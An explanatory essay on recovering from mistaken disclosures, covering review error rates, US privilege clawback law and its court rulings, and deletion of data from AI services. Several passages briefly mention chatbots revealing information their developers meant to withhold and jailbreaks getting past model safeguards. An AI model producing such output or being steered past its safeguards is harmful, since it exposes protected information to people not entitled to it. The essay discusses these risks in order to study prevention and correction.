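# Recovery After Mistaken Disclosure: When AI Deployment Can Rely on Undoing Errors and When It Cannot

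## What does it mean to rely on recovery instead of prevention?

Mistaken disclosure is the release of information, by mistake, to someone who should not have it. For example, a lawyer might send the other side a memo meant for the client, a hospital might email one patient's results to another, or a chatbot might tell a user something its developer meant it to withhold. Prevention is what institutions do before release to stop the error, such as reviewing documents, restricting access or testing a system before the public uses it. Recovery is what they do afterwards to stop, reverse, neutralise or compensate for the harm.

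An institution relies on recovery when it does less to prevent errors because it expects to repair the ones it misses. Almost every institution uses both prevention and repair, so having a repair plan is not enough to count as reliance. Suppose a law firm reads every document twice before release and also has a procedure for retrieving documents sent by mistake. It starts relying on recovery if it drops the second reading because the procedure exists. Whether that is a good decision depends on how fully the procedure can undo a mistaken disclosure.

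A mistaken disclosure involving AI can release a piece of information or the model itself. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Under hosted access, the developer keeps the weights on computers it controls, and users reach the model through an app or a programming interface. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) points out that a host can roll out a fix to every user, while nobody can recall weights after their release. Developers normally publish weights by choice, not by mistake, but a developer who comes to regret the choice is in much the same position as one whose weights leaked.

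### Why errors persist at scale

One reason to plan for repairs is that even a very good review of a very large collection can let out more than a handful of secrets. As an illustration, suppose a company in a lawsuit must hand over a million documents, of which 20,000 (2%) are privileged, meaning that the law lets the company keep them out of evidence. These are chiefly communications between lawyer and client. A review that catches 95% of the privileged documents misses 1,000 of them, and one that catches 99% still misses 200.

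They are also probably generous. In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2026) reanalysed a review of 45,004 documents from the opioid litigation. The first-level reviewers, a team of junior contract lawyers, rejected 34% of the documents that a subject expert judged relevant to the case. That rate is based on only 73 relevant documents, from a random sample of 1,000, and it measures errors about relevance, not privilege. If reviewers missed privileged documents at the same rate, 6,800 of the 20,000 would be disclosed. *To Redact, or not to Redact?* (2026) tested older machine-learning classifiers on a privilege that protects the internal deliberations of government. The best of them caught 78% of the sensitive sentences in the easiest batch of documents and 60% in the hardest.

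Part of the trouble is that reviewers disagree about what they are looking for. Cormack and Grossman cite a test in which one expert judged the same records at different times. The number of documents marked both times, divided by the number marked at least once, was between 0.60 and 0.81. An error rate of zero has no clear meaning when the standard varies that much. A cautious reviewer can withhold everything doubtful, but then the other side does not get documents it has a right to see. Careful review also costs money. Federal Rule of Evidence 502 is the US rule on what a party loses by disclosing privileged material. Its committee note, as published by U.S. Courts, cites a 2002 case in which checking email before handing it over would have cost one defendant $120,000 and another $247,000.

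A chatbot has a far lower error rate but handles a far larger volume. If it discloses something it should not in one conversation out of a million, a billion conversations produce about 1,000 disclosures. A hundredfold improvement would still leave about ten. Volumes this large are realistic. UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that OpenAI's chatbot handled about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, and CTV News reported in 2026 that OpenAI had since passed one billion active users. At a rate of one error per million messages, which is again invented, 2.5 billion messages would produce 2,500 errors a day.

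Testing before release does not easily find errors this rare. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, observe that test sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. They write the chance of at least one failure in *n* queries as

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ),

where pᵢ is the probability that query *i* produces the bad output. If every query has the same probability *p*, this becomes 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Take *p* as one in a million. A test of 1,000 queries then has about a 0.1% chance of showing even one failure, so the developer will almost always see a clean result. Over a billion queries, at least one failure is as good as certain. Even at one in a billion, the chance over a billion queries is about 63%.

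Developers can estimate the risk of a failure before it occurs. Jones and colleagues estimate how likely each test query is to produce the bad output, including queries whose sampled answers all looked safe, and extrapolate from the most dangerous ones. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) finds that rewording a query without changing its meaning can shift the probability of a harmful answer, so an estimate for one query is a poor guide, but estimates over many queries can approximate the risk on new ones. Developers can use such forecasts to fix the worst cases before release, though this usually lowers the forecast risk without eliminating it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, similarly acknowledges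 in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that perfect resistance to jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards, does not appear possible today.

"Some errors are inevitable" does not, however, excuse any particular error. On January 30, 2026 the US Justice Department released 3.5 million pages, 2,000 videos and 180,000 images about the financier Jeffrey Epstein, whom prosecutors had charged with sex trafficking; the count comes from KTVU's *Epstein files latest* (2026). The department had put 500 reviewers on the files, according to a statement in OPB's *Powerful people, random redactions* (2026). Names, email addresses and nude photographs of possible victims still got through, as Sisak, Neumeister and Marcelo (2026), in *Government says it's fixing thousands of documents in Epstein-related files*, reported. Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche put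 the errors at ".001 percent" of the material. Taken literally, that is 35 pages out of 3.5 million, yet the department withdrew several thousand documents. (One in a thousand, which is 0.1%, would fit better.)

Department officials later called errors inevitable, according to OPB's *Justice Department publishes missing Epstein files involving uncorroborated claim about Trump* (2026). Two lawyers for the victims rejected that defence, telling the court that the department already had the victims' names and that its task was to black them out before publishing. The lawyers seem to be right. The arithmetic shows that a review of millions of pages will miss something, but Sisak and colleagues describe a review that caught a name on one copy of a file and missed it on another, and the arithmetic does not make that error inevitable. Searching for names already on a list takes little effort, and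 it remains necessary even when there is a plan for repair.

### Five things called recovery

Computer engineers took the step from "errors will happen" to "design for repair" a generation ago. Brown and Patterson (2001), in *Embracing Failure*, argued that failures of hardware, software and people are inevitable and that builders of internet services should put their effort into recovery. Fox (2002), in *Toward Recovery-Oriented Computing*, gave the idea a formula. Availability, the share of time a system works, is

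A = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR),

where MTTF is the mean time to failure and MTTR the mean time to repair. A system that runs for 99 hours and then needs one hour of repair is available 99% of the time. Doubling the running time to 198 hours raises this to about 99.5%, and so does halving the repair to 30 minutes. Faster repair can therefore stand in for fewer failures. Fox's example was an outage of 280 minutes at the auction site eBay in April 2002: one outage of six minutes every week would have given the same availability, and hardly anyone would have noticed.

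The formula works for outages because customers are more or less where they were once service returns. After a mistaken disclosure, the recipient still knows what the message said even when the sender has fixed the mailing list. Fox's group also built an undo function for a mail server, which let an operator reverse an administrative mistake, but this kind of undo can change only what is still inside the system. For disclosures, then, what a repair does matters as much as how fast it is, and people use the word "recovery" for at least five different things.

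| What the repair does | Everyday example | Does it restore the earlier state? |
|---|---|---|
| Stops further spread | Deleting a photo posted to the wrong group chat | No. Those who saw it have seen it, and some may have saved it |
| Gets the copies back | A neighbour returns a letter the postman left at the wrong house | Yes, if nobody opened or copied it. Otherwise only the paper comes back |
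| Bars use of the information | A judge tells jurors to disregard a remark | No. They still know it, but it should not count |
| Makes the information useless | Changing a password after emailing it to a stranger | In effect. The stranger knows the old password, but it opens nothing |
| Compensates the victim | A clinic pays a patient whose records it exposed | No. The patient has money in place of privacy |

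Stopping the spread of information and barring its use are both forms of containment, which limits the further effects of a disclosure without undoing it. Only the return of an original that nobody has read or copied fully reverses the disclosure. Making the information useless comes close because it restores the protection that the secret gave, even though the information is no longer secret.

The Epstein release shows how unevenly these repairs can work after a single error. The department pulled files when victims flagged them and aimed to repost redacted versions within 24 to 36 hours. This slowed the spread but did not retrieve copies already made. Reporters at the German broadcaster DW obtained files from the first days of the release through a public preservation project. By comparing digital fingerprints, they found that the official site had since dropped more than 500,000 of them,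 for whatever reason. DW's *Epstein files* (2026) also reports that dozens of files with identifying details were still on the official site six months after the release. One woman, whose banking details appeared in 51 entries, tried to shut down her cards and accounts, as Sisak and colleagues report. A bank can replace her card number, but she can't replace her name or face.

As for use, some of the files named the defendants in an unrelated New York trial, so the judge had to find out whether the files had reached her jury. She questioned the jurors one by one and refused a mistrial after all of them said they had seen no news about the defendants. Compensation lagged furthest behind. In July 2026 several members of Congress introduced a bill that would let survivors sue the department.

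### The facts on which recovery depends

Five facts go a long way towards deciding which of these repairs will work.

The first is whether the discloser knows who received the information. A lawyer who emails a memo to opposing counsel has one address to write to, while a department that posts files on a public website has no list of everyone who downloaded them.

Knowing who received the information helps only if someone has power over them. A court can order a lawyer to return a document and punish one who refuses, but it can do little about an anonymous archive abroad, even if everyone knows where the archive is.

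Speed matters because more people read and copy the material as time passes. A sender who notices the mistake within a minute may reach the recipient before they open the message. In the Epstein case, the victims' lawyers wrote to the court two days after the release, which was quick by legal standards but too slow to prevent people from making copies.

How quickly recovery must happen depends on how easily the material can be copied. Duplicating a room full of paper files took days and a photocopier, and so left a trail. Copying a digital file takes seconds, and the copy is as good as the original. Model weights are also digital files, though very large ones.

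Finally, only some information loses its value. Exam questions are worthless after the exam, and a password is worthless once its owner changes it. But a medical history stays sensitive for a lifetime, and a working method for making a poison stays dangerous for as long as people can buy the ingredients.

The five facts matter more for some repairs than for others. Getting copies back works only if nearly all of them are favourable. Barring use of the information requires power over the place where it would matter, such as a courtroom, but can succeed while copies still exist. Making the information useless doesn't require knowing who received it. Changing a password, for example, locks out everyone who has the old one, whether or not its owner can identify them. Compensation is possible even when every other repair has failed, provided that someone can pay and money can make up for the harm.

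The same facts explain a limit that AI researchers have put on their own repair plans. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) argue that checks before release are unlikely to catch every catastrophic risk, so developers should prepare to restrict or shut down models already in use. They limit the proposal to models whose developer still controls access, because most such restrictions can't be enforced on openly released weights. They also don't intend it to replace prevention, and they note that good engineering practice still puts designing out hazards ahead of responding to accidents. For open weights, the priorities in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) include testing and filtering before release, because risks spread irreversibly afterward. They also include tools for tracing harmful models in circulation, because developers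 can't rely on prevention alone once the weights are public.

Institutions that handle information at scale will therefore make some mistaken disclosures however hard they try, and they have to divide money and attention between preventing the next one and repairing the last. A formula can compare the resources each takes with the harm it removes, but using it requires knowing what repair actually recovers, which differs between a privileged memo, a stolen password, a fact that a model has learned and the model itself. For which of these can an institution safely replace some prevention with recovery, and for which must it prevent the error?

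## How does US evidence law let a party take back privileged documents?

American courts have had a common system for repairing mistaken disclosures since 2008, largely because preventing them had become so expensive. In discovery, the stage of a lawsuit before trial, each side must hand over ("produce") the documents relevant to the case. It may withhold privileged communications with its lawyers and work product, which is material it or its lawyers prepared for the litigation. If a party produces a protected document by mistake, it can attempt a clawback, a demand that the recipient return or destroy the document and not use it. The demand fails if the mistake itself ended the privilege, which lawyers call waiver. Most clawback disputes are about whether waiver has happened.

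### The law before 2008

Courts used to disagree about whether accidentally disclosing a document waived privilege. The committee that drafted the present rule described three positions in its explanatory note to *Rule 502. Attorney-Client Privilege and Work Product; Limitations on Waiver*, in the Federal Rules of Evidence. A few courts held that only an intentional disclosure waived privilege. A few held that any disclosure did, even if the sender had been careful. Most found a waiver only if the sender had been careless and had failed to ask promptly for the document back.

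An accidental disclosure could also force a party to hand over related documents. Suppose a company's lawyers wrote ten memos about a faulty brake, and one accidentally reached the other side. A court that found "subject-matter waiver" could make the company hand over the other nine. In 1989 a federal appeals court held, in *In re Sealed Case*, that an accidental disclosure had this effect automatically. Moore, Patterson and colleagues (2009) quote a judge who in 1991 called accidental production "a specter that haunts every document intensive case", and they add that almost every attorney has faced it.

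Lawyers responded by checking everything. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Minutes of the Meeting of April 12-13, 2007* (2007) record that lawyers spent heavily on protecting even documents their clients cared nothing about, because one mistaken disclosure could waive privilege for other documents and in other cases. Committee members also thought fear of waiver led to "extravagant claims of privilege". The committee's draft, U.S. Courts' *Proposed Amendment to the Federal Rules of Evidence*, cites *Rowe Entertainment v. William Morris Agency*, the 2002 case about the cost of checking two defendants' email, and adds that the checking would have taken months. The committee's final note omits *Rowe* but keeps *Hopson v. City of Baltimore*, a 2005 decision in which the judge warned that reviewing "millions of documents" one by one would cost far more than the stakes justified.

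Courts can write most rules of evidence themselves, but a rule on privilege needs an Act of Congress. The chair of the House Judiciary Committee asked for such a rule in January 2006, and Rule 502 became law on September 19, 2008.

### What Rule 502 protects

Rule 502(a) deals with the other nine memos. A waiver in a federal proceeding now extends to undisclosed material only if the waiver was intentional, the disclosed and undisclosed material concern the same subject, and the two "ought in fairness to be considered together". A company that deliberately produces the one memo calling the brake safe may therefore have to produce the rest, whereas an accidental disclosure can waive privilege only for the memo disclosed.

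Whether it loses the memo depends on Rule 502(b), the default test for accidents. A party that discloses privileged material in a federal proceeding, or to a federal office or agency, keeps the privilege if it meets three conditions:

1. the disclosure was inadvertent;
2. the party took reasonable steps to prevent it;
3. the party promptly took reasonable steps to rectify the error.

The committee left the meaning of "reasonable" flexible. Judges may consider how many documents the party had to review and how little time it had, and a party that screened with advanced software may meet the standard. A party doesn't have to search through a production after sending it, but it must follow up on obvious signs of a mistake.

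The parties to a case can also agree in advance on how to treat a mistaken disclosure. Under Rule 502(e), such an agreement binds only those who made it. If two companies agree that accidental production does not waive privilege, a third company that later sues one of them can still argue that it did. Rule 502(d) provides broader protection by letting a federal court order that disclosure connected with a pending case does not waive privilege. The order then applies in every other federal and state proceeding, even against people who had no part in the case.

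A non-waiver order of this kind can also provide for the return of documents "irrespective of the care taken by the disclosing party", according to the committee. The committee wanted courts to enforce arrangements under which parties review less or not at all. In a "quick peek", for example, one party shows the other its documents before reviewing them for privilege. The committee's draft allowed non-waiver orders only where the parties had agreed to one, but the final rule lets a judge impose one without their agreement.

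Rule 502 covers only attorney-client privilege and work product, and a court cannot use a non-waiver order to excuse a separate disclosure in another proceeding. The rule also does not help people who disclose secrets outside legal proceedings. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* describes one such case, *United States v. Heppner* (2026), in which a New York federal court held that the defendant waived protection by putting privileged information into the chatbot Claude.

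### The steps of a clawback

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(b)(5)(B) sets out the procedure for taking back a privileged document. The sender notifies every recipient of the privilege claim and its basis. Each recipient must then promptly return, sequester (lock away) or destroy the document and every copy, and must not use or disclose the contents until the claim is resolved. A recipient who has already passed the document on must take reasonable steps to retrieve it. A recipient who disputes the claim can give the document to the judge under seal and ask for a ruling, so the sender must keep a copy.

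Judges often write these duties into their orders, sometimes in stricter form. The protective order that Engelmayer (2026) signed in *United States of America v. New York and Presbyterian Hospital* applies whether the sender gives notice or the recipient discovers the error first.

The procedure bars use of the document while the parties argue over it. It does not decide whether the sender still has a privilege, so the sender can follow every step and still fail to get the document back.

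### A clawback agreement that failed

That is what happened to Felman Production, a silicon-manganese maker that was claiming $39 million from its insurers for lost business. In the case known as *Mt. Hawley v. Felman*, it produced more than a million pages, about 30% of them irrelevant, including car and camera manuals. The pages it produced also included an email that a Felman manager sent to an outside lawyer on May 14, 2008. According to Chambers (2010), in *Felman Production, Inc. v. Industrial Risk Insurers*, the manager allegedly asked whether Felman should get its customers to backdate contracts to support the claim.

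The insurers had thirty lawyers reading the production. They found the email in early March 2010 and within a week attached it to a motion in which they accused Felman of fraud. They labeled the motion as sealed but did not seal it, so the email went onto the public record. Felman demanded the email back four days later.

Felman complied with its clawback agreement with the insurers. But the agreement did not provide that privilege would survive accidental production, as lawyers at the firm Paul, Weiss pointed out in 2010, and no court had made the agreement an order. The agreement did provide that a party who followed its procedure would count as having corrected the error promptly. Felman still had to show that it had taken reasonable steps to prevent the error, and it failed to do so.

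The cause was partly a software fault. An outside vendor had loaded the documents into 13 database files, which Felman's lawyers then searched for words that suggested privilege. One file had an incomplete index, so the search missed documents in it, and 328 of the 377 documents that Felman wanted back came from that file. Magistrate Judge Mary Stanley accepted this explanation but faulted the lawyers for never checking a sample of what they were about to send. They had reason to know better, because their firm had joined an earlier case, *Victor Stanley v. Creative Pipe*, after one side had searched with about 70 keywords, failed to test the results, and lost its privilege claim to 165 documents. Liskow & Lewis' *Inadvertent Disclosure of Privileged Electronic Documents Constitutes Waiver of Privilege* (2008) reports that this side had at first asked the court to approve a clawback agreement.

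On Felman's appeal, District Judge Robert Chambers upheld the ruling and went further than he needed to, writing that he did not have to examine the details of Felman's review because the number of irrelevant and privileged documents showed that it was unreasonable. This comes close to judging care by its results. A large error is good evidence of carelessness, but a single software fault can also cause one, and Rule 502(b) requires courts to consider what the party did beforehand.

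### Arena's 5,400 documents

Judge Arun Subramanian ruled on a similar demand in *United States of America v. Max McDermott* on August 10, 2026, and looked much more closely at how the error happened. Arena, a group of investment companies, had lent McDermott $10 million in 2022. Arena believed he had diverted the money, so it sued him and reported him to federal prosecutors. In December 2024 it voluntarily gave the prosecutors about 22,000 documents.

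Arena had told its outside lawyers to withhold everything privileged and had given them a list of search terms for finding it. The lawyers then told the vendor to mark a document as not privileged if it contained both a privilege term and one of seven terms connected with the opposing side, such as "McDermott" or the name of one of his lawyers. This made some sense, since an email that Arena sent to its opponent isn't confidential. But Arena had been fighting McDermott in court for over two years, and its emails to its own lawyers naturally mentioned him. The instruction released those too, including about 1,900 exchanges with the outside lawyers running the review. The lawyers could have told the vendor to look for the names only in the address fields of emails, but didn't.

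Nobody at Arena noticed for more than a year. The prosecutors charged McDermott in September 2025 and gave him the documents, as criminal procedure requires. He wanted to use eleven of them in civil litigation, and the government told Arena so on February 9, 2026. Arena claimed privilege over nine of the eleven. It sent a clawback letter within 24 hours, and within three weeks it had listed more than 5,400 documents it wanted back.

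The speed did not help. Nobody disputed that the documents would ordinarily be privileged, but Subramanian explained that a party must meet every condition of Rule 502(b). Under the balancing approach that many courts used before 2008, strength on one factor could make up for weakness on another. Arena had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the disclosure, so he did not need to decide whether it had reacted promptly enough.

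He relied on the lack of checking as well as the faulty instruction. One of Arena's lawyers had asked for a sample of 50 documents from the set marked as not privileged, but Arena offered no statement from that lawyer that anyone had read them. About 24% of the production was privileged, so a random sample of 50 would be expected to contain about 12 privileged documents, and the chance of it containing none was roughly one in a million. Either nobody read the sample, or whoever did failed to recognise documents that Arena itself described as privileged on their face.

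Arena pointed to precautions such as hiring lawyers and a vendor and running privilege searches. Subramanian agreed that each step was reasonable but read the rule as requiring steps that are "reasonable in the aggregate". He compared Arena to a skydiver who checks the weather, the fuel and the helmet but never checks that the pack contains a parachute. Having no deadline and no obligation to produce anything weakened Arena's position further.

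Arena also argued that nobody can avoid all error in a large production. "Fair enough," the judge answered, and turned to how large this error was. He listed other cases in which courts had found a waiver:

| Case | Privileged material disclosed | Share of the production |
|---|---|---|
| *McDermott* (2026) | About 5,400 of some 22,000 documents | 24% |
| *SEC v. Badian* (2009) | Not given as a count | A bit more than 5% |
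| *Inhalation Plastics* (2012) | 347 of about 7,500 pages | 4.6% |
| *Kilopass* (2012) | More than 1 document in 50 | Over 2% |
| *Washington Prime* (2024) | 119 of 9,640 pages | 1.2% |
| *Marrero Hernandez* (2006) | 2,000 of 400,000 pages | 0.5% |
| *Amgen* (2000) | About 200 of 70,000 documents | 0.3% |

Arena instead compared the privileged documents it disclosed with everything it had collected, which put the ratio at only 2.42%. Subramanian held that the relevant total is what a party produces, not what it reviews. He also said that the ratio does not decide a case by itself but can be a sign of a deeper failure. The list can't show what ratio is safe, because it contains only cases that ended in waiver, and two of them predate Rule 502. In the previous section's invented million-document lawsuit, a review that caught 95% of the privileged documents would disclose the other 1,000 in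 a production of 981,000, or about 0.1%.

A non-waiver order would have made the whole inquiry unnecessary, but probably no court could have issued one, because Rule 502(d) requires litigation pending before a federal court and Arena sent the documents nine months before the indictment. Arena had only a sentence in its cover letter saying that accidental disclosure would not be a waiver. Subramanian doubted that such a sentence even counted as a step to prevent disclosure.

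### Amazon and the wording of an order

Two disputes involving Amazon show how much can depend on the exact terms of an order. In September 2025 Judge John Chun of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington ruled on three clawback requests by Amazon in an antitrust suit brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The parties had agreed on the terms of the court's *Order Regarding Discovery of Electronically Stored Information* (2024). Under that order, production, "whether inadvertent or otherwise", did not waive privilege, and Rule 502(b) did not apply. Amazon had to make a good-faith effort to give notice within 15 days of deciding that a document was privileged, but missing that deadline would not by itself waive the privilege.

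Amazon had produced some of the documents after reviewing them a second time and deciding that they were not privileged. The FTC and its fellow plaintiffs said that Amazon had produced these documents deliberately and wanted them back because it disliked the testimony about them. According to eDiscovery Today's *Two out of Three Clawback Requests Granted for Amazon* (2025), a trade summary, Chun held that the order gave Amazon a "free hand in clawing back documents". Amazon might not have been able to take the documents back if it had relied on them itself, for instance in a court filing, but the plaintiffs did not say that it had.

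He also let Amazon take back two documents that had come up during witness testimony. Amazon had objected soon enough because it did so formally within three and a half hours, before the sessions ended.

He refused to let Amazon take back documents it had given the FTC during the investigation, before the lawsuit began. A later agreement "deemed" those documents produced in the lawsuit "solely as a matter of convenience", but he did not think this wording was clear enough to make the non-waiver order retroactive. Rule 502(b) therefore applied, and Amazon had not claimed that it produced the documents inadvertently. *Amazon Still Can't Claw Back FTC Probe Documents* (Koenig, 2025) reports that he declined to reconsider in December 2025. Andrew Peck, a retired judge quoted in Exterro's *Amazon Wins Broad Privilege Protection Under Its ESI Order*, concluded that even a well-drafted non-waiver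 order does not cover earlier productions.

Less than five months before the antitrust ruling, the same judge had refused Amazon's request in a group of private antitrust cases (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, *De Coster v. Amazon.com, Inc*, 2025). Those parties also had a protocol with non-waiver language. But they had later agreed a protective order that dealt with "inadvertent" production and invoked Rule 502(b). Chun held that this order governed documents a party had reviewed before producing them, so Amazon had to show that it had made a mistake. Amazon had told the court that more than 200 lawyers had helped re-review nearly 140,000 entries on its lists of withheld documents, sometimes holding many meetings over a single document. Chun concluded that after that much deliberation, the release was a judgement call Amazon regretted rather than an accident.

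Together with *McDermott*, this ruling puts careful senders in an awkward position. Arena lost because it had checked too little, while Amazon's checking became evidence that it had meant to disclose. A reviewer who reads a document closely but gets the law wrong has still made an error in the ordinary sense, and some courts treat it as one. In *Epic Games v. Apple*, Apple had re-reviewed 54,000 documents in a few weeks, and another court considered the size and speed of that review when it let Apple take back several of them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), a business lobby, reports that it urged the federal appeals court above Chun to step in and that the court refused in June 2025. A party is safer getting an order like the one in the FTC case, which makes the distinction irrelevant.

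### How accurate is privilege review?

Rule 502(b) rewards reasonable precautions, but there is little published measurement of how well they work. Maura Grossman, who co-wrote the opioid-litigation study in the previous section and was McDermott's expert witness, estimated that privileged documents make up "well below one percent" of a production when lawyers sample and check properly. She gave this estimate on behalf of one side, and it is a share of everything produced, which can be small even when reviewers miss many privileged documents. In the million-document example, a review that missed one privileged document in ten would let 2,000 through, only 0.2% of the production.

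Human reviewers often disagree about which documents are relevant. Cormack and Grossman collected earlier comparisons in which pairs of professional reviewers judged the same documents. Of the documents that at least one reviewer marked as relevant, both marked between 16% and 35%. Privilege may be easier to judge than relevance in some documents, since a lawyer's name is a strong clue, and harder in others, such as an email that mixes legal and business advice.

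Disagreement of this kind also makes automated review hard to grade. Researchers usually report recall, the share of privileged documents that a method finds, and precision, the share of the documents it flags that are privileged. *An Empirical Study of the Application of Machine Learning and Keyword Terms* (2019) used both to compare a machine-learning model with a list of more than 5,500 keywords. It treated the attorneys' coding as correct, so a privileged document that the attorneys overlooked could not count as a miss for either method.

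Newer work uses language models. Huffman, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting the Randomness of Large Language Models (LLM) in Text Classification Tasks*, found that these models identify privileged documents effectively. Changing the settings that control how much a model's answers vary made little difference, but a method that exploited the variation improved accuracy. Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026) describes a lawyer's experience with a commercial tool from Relativity. Relativity markets the tool as favouring recall over precision, meaning that it flags too many documents in order to miss few, and the lawyer found this to be true. The tool sorted documents into categories, which helped the lawyer decide what to check first, but people still had to validate the results. This account is useful, but it comes from one user and gives no error rate.

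In June 2026, DecoverAI, which sells document-review software, tested how well nine language models judged the relevance of 100 documents. According to ComplexDiscovery's *On a 100-document responsiveness test, model price did not predict accuracy*, the most expensive model came next to last. The cheapest, at one sixty-eighth of the price, scored 0.075 below the leader on a 0-to-1 scale that combines recall and precision. The test did not measure how well the models identify privileged documents, and 100 documents are too few to reveal rare errors.

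The largest losses described above came from a bad instruction written by Arena's lawyers and a broken index that Felman's lawyers relied on, not from individual misjudgements. Errors like these release documents in bulk, and a check of the final production has a fair chance of exposing them. Paul, Weiss doubted that sampling would have saved Felman, because only 377 of at least 443,000 documents were at issue. The formula from the previous section, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, suggests that this depends on the sample size. With *p* at 377/443,000, a random sample of 50 documents had about a 4% chance of including one of the 377. A sample of 2,400, the size Grossman recommended for Arena, had about an 87% chance, although the reviewer would still have had to recognise the problem.

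### What a clawback leaves behind

A successful clawback cannot make the other side's lawyers forget what they read. In *De Coster*, Amazon asked the plaintiffs to destroy every copy of three documents, delete them from their databases, remove their contents from the lawyers' notes, and refile a major motion without mentioning them. Even if the judge had agreed, the plaintiffs' lawyers would still have known what was in the documents.

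That knowledge is useful even to a lawyer who obeys the order. A lawyer who has seen a damaging email knows which witness to question and which other records to request, and may not be able to say afterwards whether a question came from the email or from ordinary preparation. Magistrate Judge Stanley gave this as one of her reasons for ruling against Felman. *Failure to Test Keywords by Sampling a Prominent Consideration in Court's Finding* quotes the passage in which she called the email "a bell which cannot be unrung" and wrote that it had greatly influenced the insurers' document requests and their questions to witnesses.

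Delay makes this worse. The prosecutors had Arena's documents for about 14 months before Arena asked for them back, and McDermott had them for several months. Rule 26(b)(5)(B) would have barred further use from the day of the notice, but it cannot undo the earlier reading.

### Objections to easy clawback

Letting parties take back privileged documents may make them careless. Subramanian made a similar argument about the default test, saying that if a couple of sensible steps were enough, a party could hire a lawyer and a vendor and never lose its privilege, however badly they did the work. A broad non-waiver order removes the need for even those steps. The committee intended this because it wanted to cut the expense of careful review. The best reply is that the sender still has a strong reason to be careful, because the opponent can read whatever it discloses by mistake, and a party that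 skips review mostly risks exposing its own secrets. The reply is weaker when a privileged document contains somebody else's secrets, such as an employee's medical history in a memo about a dismissal, because the employee had no say in how carefully the company reviewed its files.

Opponents of easy clawback also fear that parties will abuse it. A recipient may build a case around a document for months and then have to give it up because the sender changed its mind. The FTC accused Amazon of something like this, but under the broad order the accusation did not matter. A sender can't use a document for its own purposes and then claim it back, and the recipient can always ask the judge to decide whether the document was privileged, but neither safeguard compensates the recipient for work it has to redo.

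The committee also hoped that a safer clawback would discourage parties from withholding documents that are not privileged, because a lawyer in doubt could produce a document with little risk. Amazon's record gives little support for that hope. In a separate consumer-protection case, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting FTC's Motion for Sanctions* (2025) gave the agency 90 more days of discovery after Amazon produced documents late. It also barred Amazon from relying on documents produced after March 19 unless the court allowed it. A ruling the following month found that Amazon had withheld 70,000 documents in bad faith, according to MLex's *Amazon moves to block 'bad faith' order from admission to trial* (2025). In July 2026, a judge in the antitrust case, the one with the broad non-waiver order, told Amazon to hand over several documents that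 it had wrongly claimed as privileged and called for another review, as Law360's *Federal Trade Commission et al v. Amazon.com Inc* (2026) reports. One company's conduct can't settle the question, but the non-waiver order clearly did not stop the over-claiming in that case. Such an order removes the fear of waiver, but a party may still withhold a document simply because it is damaging.

The deepest disagreement is over how clawbacks affect the privilege itself, which is meant to let clients speak frankly to their lawyers by assuring them that nobody else will hear. Arguably, regularly sending privileged documents to the other side and getting them back erodes that assurance, even if no jury ever sees them. Strict waiver erodes it too, since a client can lose the privilege through a lawyer's mistake. Arena lost its claim to 5,400 documents because of an instruction its lawyers wrote, and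 Subramanian held that hiring others to do the review was no excuse. In its draft, the committee called the default test a compromise between treating privileged information lightly and punishing every accident. A clawback is clearly better than waiver for a client who has already made a mistake. But for a client deciding how much to tell a lawyer, how often documents get out at all may matter more, and neither rule guarantees that they won't.

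### Why a court can do this

Three features of litigation make clawback work as well as it does. First, the sender knows who has the documents. They go to named lawyers, and in a case like the FTC's each document has its own number, so a clawback notice can list exactly which documents must be returned. Arena could write to the prosecutors within a day because it knew where it had sent everything, and the prosecutors knew they had passed the documents to McDermott.

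A judge also has power over those recipients. The lawyers on both sides have to appear in the same court again, and a party that ignores an order risks losing discovery rights or the use of its own evidence. A non-waiver order also binds people outside the case, so they cannot argue in another American court that the disclosure waived the privilege.

Perhaps most important, a privileged document usually does its damage in court, where a judge can exclude it. Felman's email was dangerous chiefly because it could help prove fraud in the same case in which Felman had disclosed it. If Felman had kept its privilege, the court could have barred the insurers from using the email even after they had read it and put it on the public record. If the email had described a secret manufacturing process, a competitor could have copied the process from the public file and used it without going to court.

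## Can confidential information be removed from an AI system?

A clawback notice tells lawyers to return, lock away or destroy a document, but they may have already given it to an AI tool. In EDRM's *Unicorn Rejects A.I. Protective Confidentiality Order* (2026), the lawyer Michael Berman asks how a recipient could comply then. For example, a lawyer on the other side might have uploaded the memo about the faulty brake from the previous section to a chatbot the day before the notice came.

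The answer depends mainly on whether anyone has trained a model on the memo. When the lawyer asks a chatbot about the memo, the service puts the memo's text next to the question, and the model computes a reply from both without changing its weights. If the provider later includes the conversation in its training data, the memo can change the weights. Until then, every copy is ordinary stored data that somebody can find and delete.

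### Copies outside the model

When the lawyer deletes the conversation, it disappears from the lawyer's account. The provider usually keeps a copy for longer, in logs that help it investigate faults and abuse and in backups that it overwrites on a schedule. In 2025, OpenAI said it erased deleted chats within 30 days. That August, Anthropic announced it would keep consumer chats for up to five years if users let it train on them, and for 30 days if they did not.

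A court can interrupt this deletion schedule. In May 2025, a magistrate judge hearing copyright claims against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have erased, including chats that users had deleted. The requirement lasted until September. A court can also release data that a provider still holds. In *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, Owen (2026) reports that a California judge made one user's chat logs public over OpenAI's objection, in lawsuits about a mass shooting in British Columbia.

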